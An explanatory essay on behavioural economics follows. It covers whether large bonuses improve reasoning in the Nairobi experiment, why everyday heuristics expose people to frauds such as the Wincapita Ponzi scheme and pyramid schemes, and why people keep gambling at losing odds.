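Each student first answered two questions for no extra pay, and then two questions of another type for a bonus. The bonus was 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30) for 636 of the students and 13,000 shillings ($130) for the other 600, and one of the two answers, picked at random, decided whether they won it. The median student had a monthly income of 12,000 shillings, so the larger bonus was worth more than a month's income. Enke and colleagues assigned the two bonuses at random, which makes this the cleanest comparison in the study. They used four types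 of question:

- **Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer.** One was the bat-and-ball problem, and the other was similar.
- **Base rates.** These resemble the problem of the Blue and Green cabs. In one, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. The chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.095), or about 7.8%, but most people's answers are far too high. Students also answered a version with counts of women and a diagram.
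- **Testing a rule.** Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown. Which ones should you turn over to check that every even number has green on the back? The answer is 8 and brown, because only an even number with brown on the other side would break the rule. In another version, the student has to check that everyone drinking alcohol in a bar is at least 18. The cards show a beer drinker, a soda drinker, a 16-year-old and a 25-year-old, and the answer is the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.
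- **Anchoring.** Students estimated quantities, such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, after comparing them with an irrelevant number.

With the larger bonus, students took 39% longer on average. The table shows the results for the first three types of question, which have a clear right answer:

| Question | Correct with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus | Change in time taken |
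|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | +10 points | +35% |
| Base rates, as percentages | 11% | −3 points | +47% |
| Base rates, as counts | 25% | +8 points | +52% |
| Rule about numbers and colours | 19% | −5 points | +30% |
| Rule about drinking age | 59% | +3 points | +28% |

Only the improvement on the puzzles was statistically significant. The large bonus didn't reduce anchoring. With either bonus, increasing an irrelevant number by 60 raised the average estimate by about 30.

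The evidence that pay made no difference is strongest for the two abstract versions, where Enke and colleagues can rule out improvements of more than three or four percentage points. For the easier versions, the data are compatible with improvements of up to 18 points for base rates and 14 for the drinking rule, so a large reward may help somewhat when people can picture the problem. Even with the large bonus, people got more than a third of the answers wrong on every type of question in the table.

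Experts expected pay to matter more than it did. Enke and colleagues asked 68 people with a background in experimental economics to predict the results, and on average they predicted that performance would be about 25% better with the large bonus than with the small one. A 1999 review had found no replicated study in which higher pay alone eliminated violations of rationality, but few experiments had offered anything close to a month's income.

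The result also counts against one resource-rational explanation of anchoring. In 2018, Lieder and others proposed that anchoring is a sensible way to save mental effort. Their model predicts less anchoring when accuracy pays more, but Enke and colleagues found no such effect.

### More effort without a better method

Like the people choosing gambles, the Nairobi students thought harder when it paid to, but the extra thinking rarely led them to the right answer.

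Across all the tasks, students who spent an extra minute on a question were about one percentage point more likely to get it right. If the extra minute caused the improvement, it was worth 0.01 × 13,000 = 130 shillings with the large bonus, or half that, 65 shillings, because only one of the two answers counted. A student who earned 12,000 shillings for 160 hours of work would make 1.25 shillings a minute. By this estimate she should have kept thinking for much longer, but the large bonus added only 72 seconds per question. With the small bonus, an extra minute was worth only 0.65 shillings, so she had little reason to continue.

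The estimate is rough, because the students who took longer may have differed in other ways, and extra time probably stops helping at some point. It also averages over people in very different situations. Another minute may greatly help someone who half remembers how to solve the problem, but someone who is using the wrong method may not benefit even from another hour.

The two versions of the card problem suggest that the method matters more than the effort. They have the same logical structure, but with the small bonus students solved the drinking version 59% of the time and the abstract version only 19%. Changing the story raised the success rate by 40 percentage points, while multiplying the bonus by 100 made almost no difference. In the drinking version, students could apply what they knew about catching rule-breakers, but they had no similar knowledge to apply to numbers and colours.

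The large bonus clearly helped on the puzzles, and this exception fits the explanation. The puzzles' tempting answers are easy to disprove, so a student who makes the effort to check can find her mistake without learning a new way to think about the problem.

But she will check only if she suspects a mistake, however much money is at stake. On a scale from 0 to 7, students rated their confidence at 6.2 on average for both the puzzles and the card problems, although they got most of the puzzles and most of the abstract card problems wrong. Their confidence hardly changed with the size of the bonus.

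If people lack a method, teaching them one should help. Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, tested this with a route-planning game in which players pay to reveal the rewards along each path. A computer found a good strategy for the game, which was to choose a destination by its own value and then plan the path to it. People who learned the strategy did significantly better on problems that required planning up to eight steps ahead. This shows that lack of effort wasn't the only thing holding them back, although the strategy was designed for this game and may not help much elsewhere.

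Together, the experiments support the idea that people adapt their thinking well to tasks they have practised, and much less well to unfamiliar ones. The gambling tasks were probably new to most participants, but each participant had 20 or 40 similar choices to practise on. The Nairobi students had only two paid questions of one type. The studies also differ in their participants, rewards and measures of success, so familiarity may not be the whole explanation. A stronger test would vary practice and pay in the same experiment. If familiarity is the explanation, a large bonus should help much more after people have learned a method that works.

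Many of life's most expensive decisions are more like the Nairobi questions than the gambles. Like the retirement saver, someone choosing a mortgage gets little practice, and extra hours won't help her much if she is comparing the wrong figures.

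## Why do cheap rules of judgement leave people open to fraud?

Someone facing an expensive and unfamiliar decision often relies on a cue, such as a friend's recommendation, an official letterhead or a record of good returns. This saves time and usually works, because most friends are honest and most official letters are real. A fraudster produces the cue without the thing it normally indicates. He copies the letterhead, or pays the friend such good returns at first that she sincerely recommends him.

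*Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud*, a paper on the website of Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, looks at frauds in which victims send the money themselves. It identifies four tendencies that make people susceptible: they respond to scarcity, trust others, assume that what looks genuine is genuine, and give in to pressure to decide quickly. All four are reasonable when the shortage, the friend, the document and the deadline are real.

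### When is a $5 check worth it?

Suppose one offer in 1,000 is fraudulent and a fraud costs the victim $2,000. A woman can check an offer for $5 worth of her time, and the check catches 90% of frauds. Checking saves her an average of 0.001 × 0.9 × $2,000 = $1.80 per offer, which is less than $5, so she does better to trust every offer and lose an average of $2 on each.

Fraudsters then learn that people like her don't check, and they send more offers until one in 20 is fraudulent. If she keeps her old rule, she now loses an average of $100 per offer. Checking would prevent $90 of that loss, bringing her average loss to $15 per offer, including the cost of the check.

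Checking saves her money on average once more than one offer in 360 is fraudulent, but she may not notice when fraud passes that rate. If one offer in 100 is fraudulent, checking saves her an average of $18 for every $5 she spends, yet she has a 37% chance of receiving 100 offers with no fraud among them. She would then conclude from experience that the old rule still works.

The amount of fraud depends on how people look for it, unlike London's temperature, which forecasts don't affect. Suppose each attempt costs a fraudster $500. If nobody checks, he makes a $1,500 profit every time. If five people in six check, he succeeds only a quarter of the time and just breaks even. More fraudsters join in when fewer people check, but if more people check, fraudsters give up and checking is no longer worth the $5 it costs. In this simple model, neither universal trust nor universal checking can last,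 so some people will lose money even if everyone chooses sensibly.

Fraudsters can also make their offers look as good as they like. Even when everyone is honest, the optimiser's curse is a reason to distrust the best-looking offer, and fraud makes that reason stronger.

### Habits and hooks

In *Nobody's Fool*, the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris explain fraud in terms of four habits and four hooks. The habits are focusing on the information in front of us, predicting from past experience, staying committed to our assumptions, and being efficient, which means asking too few questions. The hooks are features that make a claim attractive: consistency, familiarity, precision and potency (a small cause with a big effect). People are right to find a precise figure reassuring, because it usually means somebody measured something, but a fraudster can make one up.

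In *Fraud exploits tendencies that serve us well most of the time*, Lea (2023), a psychologist who has studied scams, interviewed Simons and Chabris about their book. He took their thesis to be that people are open to fraud because they have to rely on heuristics. Simons and Chabris replied that they mean something wider, which includes habits. They see a heuristic as an active way of deciding that is incomplete but good enough, whereas a habit may involve no deliberation or decision. For example, a shopper comparing the prices of two printers may overlook the cost of ink, which the makers have hidden, without ever having decided to ignore it.

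Many psychologists also use the word "heuristic" for rules that people follow without realising it, so the disagreement is partly about words. But whether people choose a rule knowingly affects how they can protect themselves from fraud. Someone who has chosen to trust every offer can change her rule when fraud becomes common, but someone who does so out of unnoticed habit has to notice the habit first.

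Lea asked whether some frauds depend on none of these habits and hooks. Simons and Chabris leave out plain theft, such as a hacker taking card details from an honest shop. They admit that they may have tried too hard to fit their examples to their framework, but they find it hard to imagine a scam that falls outside it. That may be because the list is so broad. Almost anyone who believes anything relies on what she can see, what she expects or what sounds familiar.

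They also acknowledge that researchers only learn about a fraud when someone notices and reports it. Undetected frauds may work differently. For instance, a charity worker who pockets donations may never need to persuade anyone of anything unusual. Even a complete list of frauds would leave out the times when the same habits led people to trust someone honest, so we couldn't tell from it whether a habit does more harm than good.

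Simons and Chabris argue that victims aren't knowingly taking a sensible risk, because if they were, they would be less surprised and regretful afterwards. This isn't convincing. A woman who skips a $5 check because only one offer in 1,000 is fraudulent has made the right choice, but she will still be upset if she loses $2,000.

Lea's last challenge was that heuristics often do nearly as well as optimal decisions, so checking everything may not be worth the trouble. Simons and Chabris agree that nobody should check everything. They say the hard part may be spotting the few decisions where a mistake would do serious harm.

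### A club for currency traders

The operator of a Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors with later investors' money and calls it profit. In *How Do Investment Ideas Spread through Social Interaction?* (2016; final version in the *Journal of Finance*, 2019), Rantala studied Wincapita, a Finnish Ponzi scheme, using police files with details of more than 3,000 investors.

Wincapita was a Finnish investment fraud that ran from 2003 to 2008. One man with a background in computer programming operated it through a website and answered emails under invented names so that it seemed to have a large staff. He claimed to make money from bets on horse races, and later from currency trading, but he never traded. Over 10,000 people joined, about one Finn in 500, and they paid in more than €100 million. The median investor put in €8,000, and the typical investment was about 23% of a year's income before tax.

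The early payouts were persuasive. Investors could withdraw their money only after six months, with returns of several hundred percent. The median recruit joined seven months after the person who invited him, and most joined after that person had made a profit. But a payout is weak evidence of honesty, since Ponzi schemes also pay their investors until they collapse. Returns that large should have counted heavily against the club.

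Such returns can't continue for long. Suppose every member invests the same sum and takes out three times as much six months later. Three newcomers have to replace each member who leaves, so a scheme that starts with 100 people would need 5.9 million new members after five years, more than the population of Finland. Wincapita lasted as long as it did partly because only 26.5% of investors ever withdrew anything.

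People could join the Ponzi scheme only if a member who knew them personally invited them. Members earned €200 in their club accounts for each person they brought in, plus 20% of that person's supposed profits. The inviter had the higher income in 61% of pairs, and *Keeping Up with the Ponzis* (Rantala, 2017) found that people invested more when their inviter was older, richer or better educated than they were. Most inviters presumably believed what they said, but while a friend's honesty is a good sign that she believes in an investment, it doesn't show that she has checked it.

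Each investor could also assume that others had done the checking. Suppose an investor initially puts the chance of fraud at 10%. If ten earlier investors had each checked independently, with a 50% chance of detecting a fraud, and found nothing, he could lower that to about one in 9,000. If all ten had relied on each other instead, the chance would still be 10%, but he couldn't tell the difference just from seeing that they had invested.

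In September 2007, a television journalist reported that the investment club Wincapita might be a Ponzi scheme. Many investors later told the police that the programme had strengthened their faith in the club. Because the authorities had taken no visible action, these investors concluded that officials must have investigated the club and found it sound. In fact, the financial regulator had decided that the club fell outside its remit. About 26% of investors joined in 2008, within about two months before the collapse.

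According to Advisor Perspectives' *Lessons from a Ponzi Scheme* (2016), based on an interview with Rantala, anyone who looked into the club's corporate structure should easily have discovered the fraud. If this check took a day's work worth €150, it was worthwhile for an investor with €8,000 at stake as long as the chance of fraud was above about 2%. Knüpfer, Rantala and colleagues later found in *Household Responses to Phantom Riches* that victims' income from work fell by 6% a year, which cost them twice as much as they had lost in the scheme. Counting that lost income, the check was worthwhile if the chance of fraud was above about 0.6%. Anyone promised several hundred percent in six months should have put the chance far higher, so investors who skipped the check were following a bad rule and were not just unlucky.

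Perhaps some investors suspected the truth and hoped to get out in time. Rantala thinks this would have been a poor plan, because the club could have collapsed during the six-month wait, and Finnish law takes away the proceeds of a crime even from people who acted in good faith. Only 1.2% of investors said they had left before the end.

A few people did most of the recruiting. Three-quarters of investors invited nobody, and the median inviter brought in two people, but one brought in 120. The most active recruiters tended to be high-earning men who met many people, such as managers, sales representatives and active members of religious communities. Everyone in the network Rantala reconstructed was within 15 invitations of the founder. In simulated networks with the same average number of invitations spread more evenly, reaching that many people took a chain of 161 invitations. A few trusted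 people who don't check an investment can therefore mislead thousands.

Bosley and Knorr (2018), in *Pyramids, Ponzis and fraud prevention*, found a similar pattern in the United States. They used data on more than half a million participants in the pyramid scheme Fortune Hi-Tech Marketing and found that it did well in counties with close-knit groups such as religious communities.

### Offering people a pyramid

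Members of a pyramid scheme earn money mainly by recruiting others. In the usual version of the Airplane Game, eight "passengers" each pay the "pilot", who leaves with the money. The others then move up and look for new passengers. Because each winner collects eight people's payments, at most one player in eight can win.

Bosley describes a pilot experiment with this game in an article for the consumer group Truth in Advertising. Undergraduates could put money into the game or into a bet with a 25% chance of winning $4. The game could pay much more, but the bet had odds they could understand at a glance.

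Bosley, Bellemare and colleagues (2019) offered a pyramid scheme to 452 people in the main experiment of *Decision-making and vulnerability in a pyramid scheme fraud*. They ran it at the 2017 Minnesota State Fair, according to a blog post by Bellemare. They prompted some participants to think carefully about the odds of winning and losing. The prompt seemed to reduce investment, but only among people who had studied beyond secondary school or scored highly on cognitive ability. The best predictors of who invested were how much people relied on probabilities when deciding and how accurate their expectations were.

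The Nairobi students had a similar problem when they thought longer for a large bonus but didn't find the right answers. Telling people to weigh the odds helps those who know how, but the rest need a rule that doesn't require the calculation.

*Why do individuals respond to fraudulent scam communications and lose money?* (Fischer, Lea and Evans, 2013) used questionnaires and other methods to study why people answer scam messages. A large promised reward and trust in the message mattered most. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* (Hanoch, Wood and colleagues, 2026), a review of fraud research, puts compliance in this and two later studies at roughly 15% to 25%. It also notes that the 2013 study found no effect from making a lottery message appear to come from an authority, so the cues that create trust may vary from scam to scam.

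One later study simulated a realistic scam instead of using a questionnaire. Researchers contacted 644 older Americans about a supposed breach of their accounts at an invented government agency, and 16.4% gave private information. Another 15% engaged with the caller but disclosed nothing.

### Why some scams are so implausible

Many emails about stolen fortunes say they come from Nigeria, even though a forged cue should look real and almost everyone has heard of Nigerian scams. Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012) offers an explanation based on the scammer's costs. Sending emails costs him almost nothing. StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) explains that his main expense is dealing with people who reply but later realise it is a scam and never pay.

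Suppose a scammer sends a million emails, earns $2,000 from each victim and spends $20 worth of time on each person who replies.

| Email | Replies | Victims | Profit at $20 per reply | Profit at $2 per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 10,000 | 60 | −$80,000 | $100,000 |
| Implausible | 500 | 40 | $70,000 | $79,000 |

The implausible email finds fewer victims, but it drives away nearly everyone who would have wasted the scammer's time. If following up a reply costs only $2, the plausible email earns more. Hanoch and colleagues report that scammers already use AI to write realistic messages in any language. If AI can also handle the replies cheaply, obvious scams may become less common.

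Herley's analysis also suggests that scammers depend on having enough potential victims. If victims become ten times rarer, a scammer may find 1,000 times fewer of them. This is because he must also be much more selective to avoid wasting money on the wrong people, which cuts the share of victims he finds by a factor of 100. Teaching some people to recognise a scam could therefore protect many who were never taught.

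This is a model of what would be profitable, so it doesn't show that scammers write bad emails on purpose. Some may just be bad at writing them.

### How much do people lose?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the US consumer protection agency, received reports of about $16 billion in fraud losses for 2025, a record and about 25% more than in 2024. Imposter scams, in which the fraudster pretends to be a bank, a company or the government, accounted for $3.5 billion. Victims reported losing the most money through bank payments, followed by cryptocurrency, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The FBI, which counts separately, recorded over $17.7 billion in online fraud losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

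*Five Fraud Stats From 2025* (2026) gives law enforcement estimates that only 2% to 6.7% of victims report the fraud. The FTC received reports of $12.5 billion in losses for 2024 but estimates that the true total may have been as high as $196 billion.

How careful people should be depends heavily on which figure is right. The reported losses for 2024 come to about $47 for each of roughly 265 million American adults, and the high estimate comes to about $740. If checking could prevent all fraud and an hour of it cost $15, the average adult should spend at most three hours a year on it by the first figure and 49 by the second. Both limits are too high because real checks miss some frauds, and individuals can differ greatly from the average. But even the higher figure doesn't justify suspecting everyone.

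### Are the victims lonely, impulsive, old or overconfident?

The philosopher Neil Levy offers another explanation of why people lose money to fraud, besides trust in forged cues. In an article for Macquarie University, he argues that many victims of long-running scams never fully believe the story and treat it more like a lottery ticket. A woman who sends money to a supposed businessman she met online may ask for proof and notice warning signs, but the thought that he might love her is immediately rewarding, and each payment is small enough to seem worth the risk.

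The lottery explanation fits the finding that larger promised rewards attract more people. The University of Plymouth's *Mass marketing scams* describes a sweepstakes experiment that also fits. Almost a quarter of people remained interested when they had to pay a fee of $5 to $100, although higher fees put people off. The explanation doesn't fit imposter scams. Someone who moves her savings because "the bank" says they are in danger isn't hoping to win anything, and Levy excludes such cases. It also doesn't fit the Wincapita investors who kept denying that the club was a fraud even after the police showed them the evidence.

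Poor self-control has more support as an explanation. Hanoch and colleagues cite surveys of more than 6,000 Dutch people and more than 11,000 internet users in which poor self-control was associated with falling for scams. Fraudsters also often demand an immediate reply. But poor self-control can't fully explain Wincapita, whose investors accepted a six-month wait for their money.

Loneliness seems to matter earlier, when people first respond to a scam. In a survey by the FINRA Foundation, an American charity for investor education, lonely people were more likely to respond to scams that offered an opportunity, such as an investment or a prize. Different factors predicted losing money, which was more likely if the organisation seemed official to people or if they hadn't discussed the offer with anyone. Both of these predictors fit the forged-cue explanation, since the victim trusted an official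 appearance and nobody else questioned it. But they are only correlations, and someone who already trusts an offer may see no reason to discuss it.

Mental decline in old age, which is often blamed for fraud, probably makes some people more vulnerable, but it can't explain why so many people in their thirties and forties lose money. In most surveys, older people report fewer frauds than younger people, though surveys may miss the worst cases because some victims have dementia and others are ashamed. But in records that investigators seized from mail-fraud businesses, the older the victims were, the more likely they were to respond again.

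Overconfidence might explain why education gives so little protection. About 38% of Wincapita's investors had a degree, compared with 28% of Finnish adults. 80% of the investors were men and 26% were entrepreneurs, and other studies have found both groups to be overconfident. However, Rantala had no data on people who turned down an invitation. Educated people may have received more invitations because they knew more people with money.

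Experiments can separate susceptibility to scams from exposure to them by making everyone the same offer. In the sweepstakes experiment, highly educated people were less likely to respond, so education may help people resist a given scam while also exposing them to more scams. Hanoch and colleagues cite studies that link overconfidence directly to susceptibility, so overconfidence may still weaken the protection that knowledge gives.

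None of these traits reliably identifies victims, and the same person may be careful one day and careless the next. The Association for Psychological Science's *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms* describes a commentary arguing that researchers should study how scams unfold in real time instead of looking for a fixed type of victim.

### Cheap rules against fraud

The usual defences against fraud are themselves heuristics. The rule "Never send money on the day someone asks for it" ignores almost everything about the request, including whether it is genuine. It works because an honest bank can wait until tomorrow, while a fraudster usually needs his victim to act before she calms down or talks to somebody.

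Applying such a rule to everything would waste a lot of time. Suppose a woman makes 200 payments a year. Ten of them begin with an unexpected call or message, and one in 20 of those is a fraud. Among the other 190, the rate is one in 1,000. With the same $5 check and $2,000 loss as before, her expected costs for the year, including checks, are:

| Rule | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never check | $1,380 |
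| Check every payment | $1,138 |
| Check only after unexpected contact | $530 |

The third rule depends on who started the conversation, a cue she can judge easily. Fraudsters can get round this too, for example by placing a false customer service number in search results so that the victim calls them.

Calling a second person brings in someone who isn't frightened or excited. Hanoch and colleagues describe a case in which a caller threatened a dentist with arrest for missing jury duty. The dentist had missed it, so the story seemed plausible, and he bought $400 in gift cards to pay the "fine". When he went back for another $400, a shop assistant told him it might be a scam. Many fraudsters try to prevent such warnings by insisting on secrecy. The journalist Charlotte Cowles, who handed over $50,000 in a shoebox, had been told not to tell anyone.

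The second person must also have a separate source of information. A Wincapita investor who consulted the friend who had invited him would have heard good news, because she was relying on the same false account information. A fixed delay would not have protected him either, because the scheme paid out for years. He needed a rule about the offer itself, such as refusing any investment whose returns he couldn't explain.

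Some rules work by replacing a cue that the fraudster controls. Levy advises people never to use the link or phone number in a message, but to contact the institution directly. The FTC lists things its staff will never do, including demanding money, making threats and promising prizes. Anyone who knows the list can hang up as soon as a caller does one of these things, without weighing the rest of the call, much as the take-the-best heuristic stops at the first cue that favours one side.

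## Why do people gamble at losing odds?

A fraudster hides the odds from his victim, but a roulette player can work hers out from the table. An American wheel has 38 pockets. A $1 bet on a single number wins $35 if the ball lands there and loses the dollar otherwise, so its expected value in dollars is

$$\frac{1}{38}\times 35 - \frac{37}{38}\times 1 = -\frac{2}{38} \approx -0.0526$$

She loses 5.26% of her stake on average, and nearly every other bet on the table has the same expected loss. Someone who cared only about average winnings would never play.

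People enjoy gambling, but enjoyment could explain any bet at any odds. A heuristic account makes testable predictions. If gamblers rely on rules that work well elsewhere, changing a feature of the game that doesn't affect the odds, such as who picks the number, should change how much they expect to win or how much they want to play. They should also hold particular false beliefs about the game.

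### Repeating what paid off

Most people repeat what has worked and drop what hasn't. Gambling rewards them often enough to mislead them for a long time. In roulette, a $1 bet on red pays even money and wins 18 times in 38. Someone who makes 20 of these bets has a 32% chance of finishing ahead. After 200 bets the chance is still 21%, and it falls below 5% only after about 1,000. Many new players will therefore be ahead after their first few evenings and have evidence that roulette pays.

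*Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) describes an experiment by Christopher Madan and colleagues in which people chose repeatedly between doors. One door always gave 20 points, and another gave either 40 points or nothing, with equal chances. People were more likely to pick the risky door if it had paid 40 points the last time they tried it, even though the odds were the same every time.

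This habit can explain why someone who wins early comes back, but not why they made the first bet. On its own, it should make people quit if they lose early.

### Numbers that are due and shops that are lucky

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a result becomes less likely after it has just happened. Charles Clotfelter and Philip Cook found it in Maryland's daily lottery in 1993. The money bet on a number fell sharply as soon as that number won, and took several months to recover.

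Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren argued in 2009 that the belief that a tail is due after a run of heads makes sense for people who see and remember only short sequences. In 20 tosses of a fair coin, three heads followed by a tail has a 75% chance of appearing somewhere, but four heads in a row has only a 48% chance. Over many tosses, the two patterns are equally common. But runs of four heads can overlap (five heads in a row contain two of them), so they bunch together and more short sequences contain none. Someone who remembers runs of heads ending more often than continuing may therefore be remembering correctly. Her mistake is to use that memory to predict the next toss, which is still equally likely to be heads or tails.

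People also make the opposite mistake and expect streaks to continue. Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett suggested in 2009 that we inherited this expectation from ancestors who foraged, because a person who finds one berry is likely to find more nearby. They asked American students and Shuar people in the Ecuadorian Amazon to predict sequences on a computer, such as whether the next tree would have fruit. The sequences were random, but both groups tended to expect streaks. The tendency was weaker when the American students predicted coin tosses, presumably because they had learned that heads and tails don't cluster the way berries do.

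Lottery players seem to treat shops the same way. Jonathan Guryan and Melissa Kearney found in 2008 that a shop's ticket sales rose by 12% to 38%, relative to other shops, in the week after it sold a ticket that won a large prize.

Both beliefs are about where to place a bet, so neither explains why people gamble at all. A roulette player who backs a number that is "due" loses 5.26% of her stake on average, as she would on any other number. The fallacy increases her losses only if it makes her bet more, or if winners share a pool. In New Jersey's lottery, where winners shared a pool, Dek Terrell found that numbers that had won recently paid more than usual, because fewer people had bet on them.

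### Control, near misses and false wins

In most activities, choosing carefully improves our chances. Ellen Langer proposed in 1975 that people carry this expectation over to games of chance, a tendency she called the illusion of control. In one of her experiments, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets. Some picked their own ticket and others took the one they were given. When Langer later asked what they would sell their ticket for, those who had picked their own wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96.

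Langer's participants may have asked a high price for a ticket they had chosen because they had grown attached to it or feared the regret of selling a winner, not because they thought they were more likely to win. In 2021, Joowon Klusowski and colleagues reported 17 experiments in which choosing rarely made people think their chances were better. People may just like to choose, so Langer's result is weaker evidence of a false belief than it seems.

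Near misses are informative in games of skill. An archer whose arrow lands just outside the target has reason to try again, but a slot machine that stops one picture short of a win is no closer to paying out next time. Luke Clark and colleagues tested near misses in 2009 with a two-reel slot machine. People found near misses more unpleasant than other losses. Near misses still made them keener to continue, but only if they had chosen the winning picture themselves. Near misses also activated some of the same brain areas as wins.

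Jeffrey Pisklak and colleagues reviewed the experiments on near misses in 2020 and ran their own. They found little support for the idea that near misses keep people playing for longer, even if near misses make people want to continue.

Modern slot machines can also make a loss look like a win. A player might bet $1 spread over 20 lines, win 40 cents on one of them, and hear the machine play its victory music even though she has lost 60 cents. In 2010, Mike Dixon and colleagues measured how much 40 inexperienced gamblers sweated while playing such a machine. They sweated about as much after these disguised losses as after real wins, and more than after ordinary losses. Players could check the result with one subtraction, but it is quicker to rely on the lights and music, which usually signal good news elsewhere. The study shows that disguised losses are exciting, but not how much more people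 bet because of them.

### Why jackpots come to mind

Lieder and his co-authors connect gambling most directly to the limits of thought. A person deciding in a few seconds can imagine only a few possible outcomes. Imagining each outcome as often as it really happens, then taking the average, works badly when a rare outcome matters a great deal. Suppose riding a motorcycle without a helmet has a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster with a utility of −1 billion, and nothing else about the ride matters much. The expected loss is about 1,000, so the rider should wear a helmet. But he would have to imagine almost 700,000 rides to have an even chance of thinking of the disaster at least once.

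Statisticians solve this problem with importance sampling. They draw the outcomes that matter most more often than they occur, then give each of them less weight in the average. Lieder and colleagues show that when the number of imagined outcomes is fairly large, the most accurate estimates come from imagining outcome $o$ with a probability proportional to

$$p(o)\times\big|\Delta u(o) - \mathbb{E}[\Delta u]\big|$$

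Here $p(o)$ is the true probability of the outcome, and $\Delta u(o)$ is how much better or worse off the agent would be with that outcome than if she had declined. $\mathbb{E}[\Delta u]$ is the average of this difference, which she is trying to estimate. Lieder and colleagues suggest that she starts by assuming this average is zero, so she imagines outcomes in proportion to $p(o)\times|\Delta u(o)|$. Her estimates will be biased but vary much less, as with the café owner who did better by following a rule of thumb than by averaging four days of her own data.

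For a choice between two options, the method reduces to a simple heuristic. The agent imagines a few outcomes, counts how often each option comes out ahead, and picks the one that does so more often. She breaks ties at random.

Lieder and colleagues apply this to a person choosing between $1 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of winning $99 and a 90% chance of losing $1. The gamble is worth $9 on average, so she should take it. Compared with taking the certain dollar, she would be $98 better off if she won and $2 worse off if she lost. Each outcome's weight is its probability times the size of that difference, which gives 0.1 × 98 = 9.8 for winning and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for losing, so about 84% of the outcomes she imagines are wins. If she imagines two outcomes, she takes the gamble 84% of the time. If she instead imagined two outcomes at their true frequencies and averaged them, she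 would take it only 19% of the time, because she would usually not imagine a win.

The same heuristic does much worse at the roulette table. The weight for winning on a single number is 35/38 and the weight for losing is 37/38, so 35 of every 72 outcomes she imagines are wins:

| | Gamble worth $9 | $1 on a roulette number |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of winning | 10% | 2.6% |
| Share of imagined outcomes that are wins | 84% | 48.6% |
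| Chance of accepting, two imagined outcomes | 84% | 48.6% |
| Chance of accepting, true frequencies | 19% | 5.2% |

Losing still comes to mind slightly more often than winning, so if she imagined enough outcomes she would decline. But the difference is so small that even after imagining 1,000 outcomes she would place the bet about one time in five. A casino can exploit a gambler who thinks this way by setting its prizes slightly below their fair value.

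So far the heuristic makes her almost indifferent to a bad bet, but it doesn't make her prefer it. To explain the preference, Lieder and colleagues also assume that the brain's sense of value is noisy. In a choice between $1 for certain and a 1% chance of $100, winning and losing come to mind equally often. Missing out on $1 is such a small loss that noise makes it feel like a gain about 48% of the time, while noise almost never makes a $99 gain feel like a loss, so her count leans towards the gamble.

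Lieder and colleagues simulated people deciding whether to buy a $2 Powerball ticket worth about $1 on average. The simulated people bought the ticket 49.7% of the time, and were willing to pay 30% more than the fair price for insurance 37.3% of the time. The model therefore explains how one person can buy both lottery tickets and insurance, which is hard to explain if people simply like or dislike risk. But someone who decided by tossing a coin would also buy the ticket half the time, so the simulation better explains why people fail to reject lotteries than why some are eager to play.

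The model also applies to memory. Lieder and colleagues describe a gambler who has lost $1 on each of 1,345 bets and won $1,000 on one. If the strength of each memory is proportional to the amount won or lost, his win counts for 1,000 and his losses for 1,345 in total. When he thinks about playing again, the win comes to mind first 43% of the time, although he has won only one of 1,346 bets and is $345 down.

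To test their account, Lieder and colleagues asked people how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015. Participants overestimated extreme events more than ordinary ones. They greatly overestimated the number of murders and slightly underestimated headaches. However, most of the extreme events were also rare, and people may overestimate anything rare. Madan's experiment with the doors avoids this problem because the risky doors gave their two results equally often. Most people still thought of the extreme result first, and those who thought of the big win first took more risks.

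When people learn the odds from experience instead of reading them, they tend to give rare outcomes too little weight. Lieder and colleagues suggest this is because a person may never have seen the rare outcome, or may have forgotten it. Their account therefore fits an advertised lottery jackpot better than a slot machine whose jackpot a regular player has never seen.

### Paying for excitement

The simplest rival explanation is that gamblers are buying entertainment and know roughly what it costs. A roulette player who makes 40 $5 bets an hour loses $10.53 on average in that time, less than many people pay for a concert. The psychiatrist George Ainslie compares a night at the casino to a suspense film. The player wins or loses a little on each of many small bets and doesn't know until the end how the evening will turn out. A lottery ticket can also be worth its price for the days the buyer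 spends imagining the prize.

On this view, near misses and lucky numbers could be part of the fun. Someone can enjoy betting on her birthday without believing that it is more likely to win. But a person who pays for entertainment should know roughly what it costs her and shouldn't regularly spend more than she meant to, and researchers can check whether gamblers meet both conditions.

### Planning to stop

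*A Model of Casino Gambling* (Barberis, 2012) uses prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose among risks. In this theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a starting point and feel losses more strongly than equal gains. They also give small probabilities too much weight, which explains why they buy lottery tickets. Barberis shows that a person who chooses this way may still enter a casino that offers only bets like red in roulette, even though these have no rare, large prize.

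People gamble at losing odds because a plan for the whole evening can turn ordinary bets into something like a lottery. Suppose a man will bet $10 on each of up to five tosses of a fair coin, and plans to leave as soon as he loses one. He has a 1 in 2 chance of going home $10 down, a 1 in 4 chance of breaking even, and a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five tosses and going home $50 up. If he gives that small chance too much weight, the evening looks attractive even though no single toss does.

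Once he starts playing, his preferences change. After four wins he is $40 ahead and the last toss is an even bet, so he no longer has a small probability to overweight. People who are ahead tend to avoid risk, so he stops and keeps his winnings. If he loses the first toss instead, he is $10 down and wants to keep playing until he breaks even. Contrary to the plan he agreed to, he quits while winning and lets his losses grow.

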